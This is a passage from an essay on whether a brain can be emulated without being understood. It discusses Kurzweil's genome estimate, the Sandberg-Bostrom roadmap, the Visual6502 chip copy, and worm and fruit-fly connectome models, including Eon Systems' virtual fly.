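
or about 65,000 times as much. Recording which neurons each synapse connects would raise the total to several hundred terabytes, since it takes 37 bits to pick out one neuron from 86 billion.

Kurzweil's estimate started from a genome of about 800 million bytes, according to a news report quoted in *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010), a MetaFilter discussion. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* gives the next steps. Removing repetition reduces the genome to 50 million bytes, and about half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. At 1,000 characters a minute, a person could read 25 million characters in about ten working weeks, while reading the 50 terabytes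 for the finished brain would take 95,000 years without sleep. The starting design is therefore well within von Neumann's standard of a lifetime's reading, but the finished brain far exceeds it.

If Kurzweil is right, designers would need to understand only the instructions from which an adult mind grows, which are much shorter than a description of the mind itself. Growth and experience would supply the rest. Turing had a similar hope when he proposed building a child's mind and then educating it.

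In his Gizmodo article, the developmental biologist PZ Myers called Kurzweil's premise "utterly false". He described the genome as a set of molecular tools wrapped in conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. A brain takes shape as its cells interact, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. For example, a gene might switch on only when a neighbouring cell releases a particular protein, so no one could work out the gene's effect from the DNA alone. A MetaFilter commenter put the objection in programmers' terms, saying that the code might be a million lines long but the virtual machine that runs it is formidable.

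Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. He had used the genome's size, along with several other arguments, to show that the brain's design is less complex than some theorists believed. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that the genome is only a seed and that the many later interactions progressively add information. Von Neumann had made a similar point in 1948, when he wrote that a gene probably contains only "general pointers, general cues".

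Kurzweil's calculation does limit how much of the brain's organisation evolution can have stored in DNA. The DNA cannot list 10¹⁴ synapses, so development must rely on general rules, and the remaining detail has to come from the fertilised egg, the laws of physics, chance and experience. But when a cell makes a protein, the protein folds by itself, whereas a programmer running the same recipe on a computer would have to model the folding or find a substitute for it. The million lines would therefore be only part of the program. A short design is also not necessarily easy to find. There are 2²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible files of 25 million bytes, a number with about 60 million digits, and the calculation does not show which of them would work.

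### The complexity brake

In 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast that superhuman AI would bring about a "singularity" by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. In their view, understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science.

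Allen and Greaves expected the opposite, because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more". Unlike premise 3, this is a claim about the rate of progress, which allows that researchers can keep advancing but holds that each further step takes more work.

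Kurzweil answered Allen in *MIT Technology Review* that people can model a pancreas without reproducing every component of every cell. They can work out what one islet cell does and extend the result to large numbers of them. He argued that the brain is also highly repetitive, as it must be if its design fits into a compressed genome of 50 million bytes.

The genome calculation only partly supports Kurzweil. General rules of growth can still produce irregular results, particularly when experience adjusts each synapse separately. The amount of repetition in the brain is an empirical question, and it may differ between the brain's wiring, cell types and algorithms. Allen and Greaves could be right that the catalogue of parts will keep growing, and Kurzweil could also be right that a useful theory can ignore most of them.

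### What copying and searching still require

Cannon (2011) replied more directly to Allen in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it, so the difficulty of understanding the brain need not delay them. This is correct about the scope of the self-understanding argument, which applies only to specification. Even there, the argument does not prove that specification is impossible. It does identify a practical difficulty, because nobody has a compact description of human thought, introspection will not supply one, and one may not exist. Copying and searching do not need that description, but each needs some understanding of its own.

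Builders who copy a brain have to know the update rules of its components. In the discussion after von Neumann's lecture, McCulloch complained that psychiatrists like himself had to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine" for which they had no blueprint. His and Pitts's theory showed what networks of neurons could compute, but to learn how a real brain performs a particular operation, he needed its wiring diagram in more detail than anatomists usually provided. Even a perfect diagram might not distinguish a synapse that grows stronger with use from one that doesn't. A copy that treated them alike could match the original for a second and then fail to learn anything. Premise 3 gives no reason to think such rules are beyond human understanding, since a synapse is far simpler than a mind. The complexity brake is a bigger obstacle, because researchers have to discover more rules if there are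 more kinds of neuron and synapse.

Designers who use automated search have to know what to reward. In chess they can reward winning. For helpful answers or sound advice they often have to rely on human judges, who can choose the better answer without explaining why. But their choices have to depend on the right things. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, shoppers comparing identical stockings tended to choose the pair on the right, then denied that its position had influenced them. A search that used these shoppers as judges could raise its score by moving its own pair to the right.

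## Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

Chalmers set out the case for copying as a short argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.
4. Therefore, there will be AI of at least human level before long, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops people from building it.

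None of the premises mentions understanding, although premise 2 may turn out to depend on it.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to do. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has argued that thinking relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that exploits the same processes. This reply supports the conclusion that AI is possible, but it does not show that a copied brain could run on an ordinary computer. Rejecting premise 1 altogether requires a view such as Cartesian dualism, in which a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

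He supports premise 2 mainly by arguing that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that any machine consists of such processes. This supports the claim that a brain can be emulated in principle, but not that we will be able to do it "before long", because simulating a brain at the quantum level may be fundamentally infeasible. Premise 2 therefore depends on finding a level of description that takes less computation to simulate and still gives the right behaviour.

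Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, since Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. A copy that behaves like a competent accountant is as intelligent as the accountant, but no more so. Chalmers notes that beyond a certain level of accuracy, emulating the same brain more accurately will not make the copy more intelligent. To get a more intelligent machine, builders would have to do something else, such as modify the copy or run many copies together on faster hardware.

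### Porting a program

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson compares copying a brain to moving a program from an old computer to a new one. Someone could study the program and write a new one that works the way they think the old one does. Or they could write an emulator, which makes the new computer run software as the old one did, and move the program across without understanding it. Hanson proposes to emulate the human brain in the same way. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he had already asked what would happen if people learned to model small units of the brain before they learned to build human-level AI.

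The analogy shows that people can copy a working system without knowing why it works, but whoever writes the emulator has to know the old computer very well. The MOS 6502, a popular processor of the 1970s and 1980s, has 56 documented instructions. A programmer who implements them all correctly can run games whose code nobody has looked at for forty years. If the programmer gets one instruction wrong, say by forgetting to carry when adding, any game that uses it may fail. The programmer can work from the 6502's manual, but there is no such manual for the brain.

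A program is a file that can be copied without examining the machine that runs it. A brain stores what it has learned in the same synapses that do its computing, so builders cannot copy what it has learned without scanning the synapses.

### How much understanding a copy needs

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that to emulate a brain, builders need a database of all the necessary low-level facts and the update rules for the brain's parts, but no theory of how the whole brain works. The facts include the shape of each neuron and the location, size and type of each synapse.

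For example, some neuroscientists think that the brain binds the features of an object together by making neurons fire in a shared rhythm. If they are right, and if the rhythm results from the properties of neurons and their connections, then an accurate model of both will produce the rhythm too, even if its builders have never heard of the theory.

Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless concede that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", both to choose the data and to test the result. A scan could record the position of every mitochondrion in every cell, and only a theory of how neurons work can tell the builders whether to bother. The roadmap's tests start with brain-like activity, such as a recognisable state of slow-wave sleep, and go on to the full range of human behaviour and learning, then to the memories and skills of one particular person. Nobody can check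 for slow-wave sleep without knowing what it looks like in a recording. (For machine intelligence, the full human range would be enough, and the builders could do without any particular person's memories.)

Understanding would also matter when a test failed. If a copy of 86 billion neurons never woke up, the cause could be an error in the scan, a bad update rule or a missing chemical. Builders with no idea how a brain wakes would have little to guide their search for the cause.

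### The roadmap's assumptions

Two of the assumptions Sandberg and Bostrom list for emulation are philosophical. Physicalism holds that everything depends on the physical, and multiple realisability holds that different physical systems can have the same mental state. They treat physicalism as convenient but unnecessary, and they need multiple realisability only to claim that an emulation would have conscious experiences. An emulation that could do a human job does not seem to need any strong metaphysical assumption.

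The others are claims about brains and computers that could turn out to be false:

| Assumption | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A computer can reproduce brain activity, or at least all of it that affects behaviour | Copies that match a brain in every measurable detail but behave differently |
| Non-organicism | Builders need to understand the parts and their interactions, but not the whole | Parts whose behaviour makes sense only in the light of a theory of the whole brain |
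| Scale separation | Below some level of detail, the particulars make no difference to the behaviour that matters | Molecular details that keep changing the behaviour of whole circuits |
| Component tractability | Researchers can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them accurately | Neuron models that keep failing to predict recordings from real neurons |
| Simulation tractability | A computer that people can actually build can run the model | Computing needs beyond any practical machine |
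| Brain-centredness | The model needs the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body | Copies that behave normally only with a complete simulated body |

Laboratories can already test component tractability one neuron at a time, but computability is much harder to test because anyone who believes in it can blame a failed copy on a poor scan.

Scale separation has the most influence on the others, since it determines which parts builders have to understand and how many of them a computer has to simulate. It can be stated with a short formula. Let *x* be the detailed state of a system, *f* the rule that changes it, and *h(x)* a coarser description of that state. The scales separate if some coarse rule *F* satisfies

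h(f(x)) ≈ F(h(x)).

When scales separate, a modeller who knows only the coarse description can predict the next coarse description about as well as someone who simulates all the detail. Scales separate very well in digital circuits. A circuit might treat any voltage below 0.8 as a 0 and any voltage above 2 as a 1. An inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1, outputs a 1 whether its input is 0.2 volts or 0.5, so an engineer can track the bits and ignore the exact voltages. Sandberg and Bostrom give turbulence as a case where the scales do not separate. Small eddies affect large ones, so predicting the large ones requires simulating both.

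In the brain, the cut-off might be at the synapse, where a simple rule for changes in strength could replace the underlying chemistry. It might instead be lower, where the concentration of a substance could replace the positions of its molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think it is less likely that modellers could ignore individual neurons and track only small columns of them, citing an experiment in which stimulating single neurons influenced sensory decisions. That result is a reason to model each neuron, but it doesn't show whether modellers can ignore the molecules inside.

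Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the experts at their 2007 workshop, and most guessed that the necessary level of detail lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also include the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Two hoped that a coarser model would be enough, and two thought that early emulations might need to represent the states and distribution of protein complexes. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no level works.

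### A chip copied from photographs

The 6502 has also been copied the way brain emulation requires, from a scan of its parts. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how a team called Visual6502 dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon through a light microscope. Software and people then traced the wiring in the images, much as they do for a connectome, and produced a list of 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and all the connections between them.

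A simulator built from this list calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. It contains no description of a game, or even of addition. When Jonas and Kording gave it the original code of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, it started all three and drew more than 250 frames of each. (They couldn't play the games, because the simulator ran at about a thousandth of the chip's normal speed and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for a joystick.)

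Jonas and Kording then treated the chip as a brain and tried to find out how it worked with standard methods from neuroscience. In one experiment, they imitated brain lesions by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game could still draw its first frame. The results were as follows:

- 1,560 lesions stopped all three games.
- 200 stopped two of them.
- 186 stopped only one.
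- 1,565 had no effect.

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) No transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*. Each helps with some simple operation, such as adding two bits, and one game may need that operation before its first frame when the others don't. A neuroscientist who found that a lesion to one transistor stopped only *Donkey Kong* might wrongly conclude that the transistor was specific to that game.

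Other methods also gave plausible but misleading results. Some transistors switched most often when the last pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some neurons respond to a certain kind of image. However, none of the examples directly helped set the brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation. A statistical analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although they were all physically the same type. The methods found some real features, including the chip's clock signal, but nothing close to what an engineering student learns about how a processor fetches and carries out instructions.

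Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too confidently from chips to brains, and they think their lesions would have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. But the experiment shows that a complete wiring diagram can be enough to make a copy run without being enough to explain how it works.

The copied chip is weaker evidence that copying requires no understanding. The photographs did not show one layer of the chip, so the team had to infer another 1,018 transistors from the circuit's layout, which they could do because they knew how engineers design such chips. They also knew what the games should look like, so they could tell when the copy worked.

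The team had two further advantages. First, they knew exactly what a transistor does. It has three terminals and behaves the same way every time, and the 3,510 they had traced were all of one type. Second, the chip's designers had deliberately separated its logic from the underlying physics, so that a slight drift in voltage would not change its answers. The simulator could therefore ignore the movements of electrons.

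### Whether neurons are like transistors

Neurons are not yet understood well enough to count as known parts. According to Jonas and Kording, the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a similar diversity of proteins at each synapse. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor and responds partly at random. A wiring diagram also omits neurons' electrical properties, which depend partly on ion channels, pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Two neurons with the same shape and connections could fire quite differently if their ion channels differed.

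It is also uncertain whether the brain's levels separate, because evolution did not select for brains that are easy to model. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that they do not separate at the level of the connectome. His main evidence is neuromodulators, substances such as serotonin and dopamine that alter how neurons respond to their inputs. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit, without changing the wiring. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse. Sleeping pills and stimulants can quickly change a person's state of mind, probably without changing the connectome.

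Mandelbaum concludes that the functions that matter for the mind may lie below the level of the neuron. The lower they lie, the more builders have to know and record, and the less emulation lets them avoid understanding the brain. If builders had to duplicate every molecule, he writes, the project would look entirely unfeasible even in the medium to long term.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a connectome is enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not hold that idea. Even the lower end of the range their workshop favoured includes neurotransmitter concentrations. Serotonin is important, but a model might need only its concentration in each small region, just as a forecaster can use air pressure without tracking air molecules. Builders would still have to learn how each type of neuron responds to each neuromodulator, so Mandelbaum's evidence makes component tractability much less certain,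 even if scale separation holds.

Mandelbaum also argues that a copy might have no motivation. On the biological theory of consciousness, which he considers unproven but a serious option, only the right kind of living tissue can have experiences. If wanting something involves feeling a certain way, a copy without feelings might want nothing and so do nothing on its own.

But an accurate copy would send the same signals to its muscles as the original. If the original brain's activity would make a hand reach for a glass of water, so would the copy's, whether or not the copy felt thirsty. The copy would fail to act only if feelings affected the brain in some way that the model left out, and Chalmers sees little reason to doubt that a computer could reproduce such an effect. In Parkinson's disease, however, the loss of cells that produce dopamine makes it hard for people to start moving, and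 a model that omitted dopamine might have similar trouble for purely mechanical reasons.

Mandelbaum is less worried about the body. He thinks that giving a copied brain a substitute for its body and surroundings, which some philosophers consider part of the mind, would be far easier than copying the brain. Hormones complicate this a little, since glands outside the brain produce cortisol and testosterone, which affect behaviour. Builders might be able to supply the hormone levels as inputs without simulating the glands.

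### Whether anyone can model a complex system

A more radical objection is that no copy of a brain can ever work. Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. This requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour, and they hold that nobody can build such a model of a complex system like the brain. They conclude that human-level AI is impossible and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument.

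They also reject Chalmers's premise that the brain is a machine. According to Philosophy News' *WHiP-The Philosophers*, they think he overlooks the difference between ordinary machines, which need an external supply of energy, and living things, which produce their own energy-storing molecules to survive and reproduce. They argue that people cannot model even an archaeum, one of the simplest single-celled organisms, because more than 100,000 of its biomolecules interact and change their properties as they do.

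The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that this confuses two kinds of "cannot". Landgrebe and Smith may have shown that nobody can fully model a complex system with today's mathematics, but they describe the obstacle as a mathematical impossibility, like writing a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. That result has been proved, and they offer no comparable proof. To rule out new kinds of mathematics, they cite the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, but even great physicists can be wrong about what their successors will discover.

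Rapaport also questions whether an artificial mind needs a perfect model. People drive cars and hold conversations with a very incomplete grasp of the world and of each other, and an artificial mind would only have to perform within the range of human ability. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith reason like someone who concludes that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, overlooking rockets. The comparison fits the claim that emulation is the only route. Chatbots trained on text now converse about almost anything, although Landgrebe and Smith wrote that people could not even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation.

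Their requirement that an emulation must predict the original is also too strict, as a very simple system can show. Take the rule

x(t+1) = 4·x(t)·(1 − x(t)).

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives about 0.448 after eight steps, but starting from 0.301, it gives about 0.719. Someone who knew the rule exactly but measured the starting value with an error of 0.001 could not predict the eighth value. Their program would still be a faithful copy, because it would behave as a system of this kind does. The softer standard that Sandberg and Bostrom suggest makes the same allowance for a copied brain, requiring only that errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

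This reply works only if builders can find the rule. If the brain were like turbulence, with details that mattered at every level, the rule would have to cover every molecule, and Landgrebe and Smith would be right in practice, whatever mathematicians later discovered. One reason to doubt the comparison is that brains keep working despite constant noise. Molecules jostle at random, synapses often fail to transmit, and a mild fever changes the speed of every chemical reaction in the brain, yet people with mild fevers can still do arithmetic. Thinking therefore cannot depend on the exact position of every molecule. But a brain that tolerates random disturbances may not tolerate the systematic removal of something it uses, as Parkinson's disease shows. A modeller who leaves out a chemical the brain needs removes it from every neuron at once.

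## What complete wiring diagrams of the worm and the fly have yielded

Researchers have complete connectomes of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly, so the two animals offer a direct test of whether people can copy a brain without understanding it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, consumer hardware can easily run a worm model, and a single graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system. If a copy of either animal fails, the likely cause is therefore missing knowledge about the brain's parts rather than a lack of computing power.

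### Why the worm's map did not give a working worm

The original worm map took 15 years to make. It records about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. It combines data from five worms. Later maps of individual animals show that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, and nobody knows how much this matters for a simulation.

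A bigger problem is that the map, like any connectome, contains no update rules, and it often leaves unclear whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. Most of the worm's neurons also seem to vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing spikes, so modellers need to know how much signal each neuron passes on at each voltage. To measure this, an experimenter has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and attach an electrode to one cell at a time, and few such recordings exist. Optogenetics, which lets researchers switch on chosen neurons with light, was first used in the worm in 2005, 19 years after the map.

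OpenWorm, an international open-science project that began around 2011, tried to simulate the worm. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, wrote that it aimed to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The project joined a model of the neurons to a simulated soft body in fluid, and filled many gaps in the data with values from other species. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulated worm can crawl in a basic way. However, signals pass from its neurons to its muscles but not back, so it can't react to what it touches or smells. Finding food, seeking a comfortable temperature and learning remain goals.

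### Signals that bypass the wiring

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured much of what the map leaves out. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. They then held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. (The other 94% are not all unconnected, since many pairs passed neither the test for a connection nor the test for its absence.)

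The researchers also built a simulation from the wiring diagram, estimated the sign of each connection from gene expression, and stimulated the simulated neurons in the same way. Pairs of neurons with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger measured ones. But across all pairs, R², a score on which 1 is a perfect fit, was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When the researchers used a computer to fit the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding connections, agreement improved but was still poor.

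Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few, weak outgoing synapses, so the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. In real worms, all three responded strongly, but the responses shrank or vanished in mutants that cannot release neuropeptides normally. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, so a modeller can't treat them all as slow changes in the worm's overall state.

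The experiment has limits. The engineered worms were sluggish even before the researchers immobilised them, and the simulation's other assumptions may account for some of the mismatch. Randi and colleagues point out that signalling by drifting molecules may work better in a tiny animal than in a mammal, where the molecules would have much further to travel. But many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and that finding doesn't depend on any simulation.

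### A worm that steers towards food

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, added the feedback between movement and sensing that OpenWorm lacked. Its simulated worm senses a chemical in its surroundings, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes what it senses next. It zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. Each of its 136 neurons has many compartments and up to 14 types of ion channel, so the model is far more detailed than a wiring diagram.

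Much of that detail came from fitting. The modellers checked five neurons against electrode recordings and derived values for the rest from neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The correlations between pairs of simulated neurons were typically off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a mean squared error of 0.076). Because the modellers tuned the network towards such recordings, the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about an untested situation. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin of the worm's nervous system.

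More recent worm models have narrower aims. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a core set of neurons that control crawling, and stimulates them one at a time to produce a map like Randi's. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* simulates how groups of neurons synchronise, and states that its simulations omit signalling outside synapses. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) moves worm models onto a brain-inspired chip. It lists the lack of complete biological data to check against as one of the field's main barriers, and faster hardware cannot supply that data.

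### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The FlyWire connectome of an adult female fly's brain contains 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version, with 127,400 neurons, into a simulation of the whole brain. They used a form of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Each neuron *i* has a voltage *v* and a synaptic input *g*, which change as follows:

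dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

The first equation pulls the voltage towards its resting value, V_rest, plus whatever input is present. The second makes the input fade. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds, so the input fades faster than the voltage can follow. When neuron *j* fires, g_i jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

w_ji = (number of synapses from *j* to *i*) × 0.275 millivolts,

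with a minus sign if *j* is inhibitory. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45, so it needs a push of 7. One spike through 100 excitatory synapses adds 27.5 millivolts to *g*, but by the time the voltage has responded, most of that has faded, and the voltage rises by only about 4.3. The neuron stays silent. If two such spikes arrive together, they would raise it by about 8.7, so it fires.

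Only part of this came from the map:

| Ingredient | Source |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | The connectome |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Software that predicts its neurotransmitter from microscope images |
| Voltages, delays and fading times | Earlier recordings and models, with the same values for every neuron |
| Effect of one synapse (0.275 millivolts) | Fitted to the feeding circuit |
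| Activity without stimulation | Assumed to be zero |
| Gap junctions, neuropeptides, neuron shape, hunger | Left out |

Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

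Because of that choice, MN9's response to sugar does not independently confirm the model. But MN9 responded in every simulation that used the real connection strengths and in only 1 of 100 when the researchers shuffled them at random, so the response clearly depended in large part on the pattern of wiring.

### How the fly model's predictions fared

The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. The model predicted that activating 11 of them would make MN9 fire. When the researchers activated the 106 types with light in real flies, 10 of those 11 made the fly lift its proboscis, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting that none would work would have been right for 87%. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 types that did work, with only one false alarm.

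Other predictions were less obvious. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, activating them suppressed MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. Activating them in real flies likewise made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but did not stop them from responding to strong sugar water. The model also predicted that six neurons were necessary for the response to plain water, and silencing five of them in real flies did reduce it.

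Grooming was a separate test, since the researchers had set the strength of synapses using feeding alone. When dust or touch disturbs a fly's antennae, sensory neurons there trigger a circuit that makes the fly brush its antennae with its front legs. Given only the sensory neurons and the circuit's outputs, the model identified the main neurons that earlier experiments had found between the two. Two groups of the antennal neurons, with 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell, looked similar on the map. The model predicted that only the first would activate that cell strongly, and recordings confirmed this. A plausible reason is that the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody had tested this in a fly.

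The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions the researchers could check. Its accuracy was 84% without the 106-type screen, in which most neurons did nothing. Raising or lowering synapse strength by 30% made little difference, but the assumptions about neurotransmitters mattered more. When the researchers treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

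Most of the errors had recognisable causes. The model missed a neuron called Usnea, which is essential for feeding and appears to rely on neuropeptides. It also missed Phantom, which probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model starts at zero activity, so Phantom has nothing to silence.

The fly model's 91% and the worm simulation's negative R² measure different things, so they don't show that flies are easier to copy. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two circuits that biologists already knew well, while Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons. Shiu and colleagues expect their model's exact firing rates to be wrong, and they cite the worm results as a reason to expect problems in circuits where much of the signalling happens outside synapses.

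Still, the fly model is the best evidence so far that a brain can be copied without understanding how it works. Its builders did not have to work out how a fly weighs sugar against bitterness, but they did need to know which neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis. Otherwise they could not have supplied an input or interpreted the output.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking around a sandpit, cleaning its antennae and eating slices of banana next to a flickering display of its brain. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Human Progress published an account describing "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". It also gave the underlying brain model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the model's score on the 106-type screen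 but not its overall accuracy.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains what the system did. The company took Shiu's brain model and connected it to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. The two then ran in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world activates sensory neurons. For example, virtual dust activates the touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae.
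2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few neurons that Eon's team picked out. Most are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Two control turning, one controls forward speed and others trigger grooming. MN9 triggers feeding.
4. Controllers in the body turn those signals into movements for the next 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

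The brain model therefore supplies only signals such as "faster" or "turn left". The body's controllers, already trained to walk by imitating real flies, determine how the six legs move. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

Eon's article is much more cautious than the announcement. It acknowledges that the demonstration used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and that the links between those neurons and the body's movements were "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand". A separately trained model supplied the visual system's activity, which had little effect on the fly's behavior. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely absent. The article concludes that the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

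Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed. Its article *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in walking and grooming can hide a brain model's mistakes. Even random signals or a different animal's brain could produce behavior that looks like a fly's, and Tuthill and colleagues demonstrated the problem by building a worm-driven fly. A programmer could get a similar video from three rules: if the antennae are dusty, groom; if there is sugar underfoot, eat; otherwise, walk towards the food.

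Andregg told The Verge that he sees uploading as having different levels, not as all-or-nothing. This is a reasonable way to describe progress, since a model can capture only some of a brain's causal structure. But by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and Eon mainly added a body. Eon could better defend the demonstration by swapping in a shuffled connectome, as Shiu and colleagues did, and showing that the virtual fly stops behaving sensibly, but its article reports no such test.

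### Adding the nerve cord

In a real fly, the work that Eon left to trained controllers happens largely in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. FlyWire covers only the brain. Biologists had mapped nerve cords from other flies, so modellers who wanted both brain and cord had to match the cut ends of neurons from two animals. The male fly connectome removes that problem because it includes the brain and nerve cord of one individual. The cord makes up about a quarter of that fly's central nervous system by volume.

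A modeller can now trace a signal within a single fly's wiring diagram, from a taste neuron through the brain, down a descending neuron and into the cord's motor neurons. Work on such models has only just begun. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) examines how much behaviour the wiring of brain and cord can produce without training, the central question that Eon's demonstration left open.

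A simulated nerve cord that made six legs step in the right order, with no trained controller, would be much stronger evidence than Eon's video. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because someone would have to decide how hard each muscle pulls when its motor neuron fires, and a generous choice could hide errors just as a trained controller does.

### How far the models are from an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, represent different cell types, use neuron models at least as detailed as point neurons (which have a single voltage and no shape) and run on the timescale of spikes. The five do not include plasticity (lasting changes in connections) or neuromodulation,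 although the full report rates models on both.

The two leading models compare as follows:

| | BAAIWorm | Fly brain model |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately all neurons | No: 136 of 302 | Borderline: 91% of the mapped brain |
| Accurate map of synapses | Partly: real wiring, fitted synapses | Yes |
| Different cell types | Partly: five measured neurons guide the rest | Barely: excitatory or inhibitory |
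| At least point neurons | Yes, with many compartments | Yes |
| Timescale of spikes | Yes | Yes |
| Plasticity | None reported | None |
| Neuromodulation | No neuropeptides | None |

The fly model's score on the first row depends on the definition of a whole brain, for which the full report requires 90% of the neurons and the online summary 95%. Eon's fly scores the same, since it uses the same brain model. (Philip Shiu, the first author of the fly model, also co-wrote the report and worked on Eon's demonstration. The online summary discloses that he holds shares in the company.)

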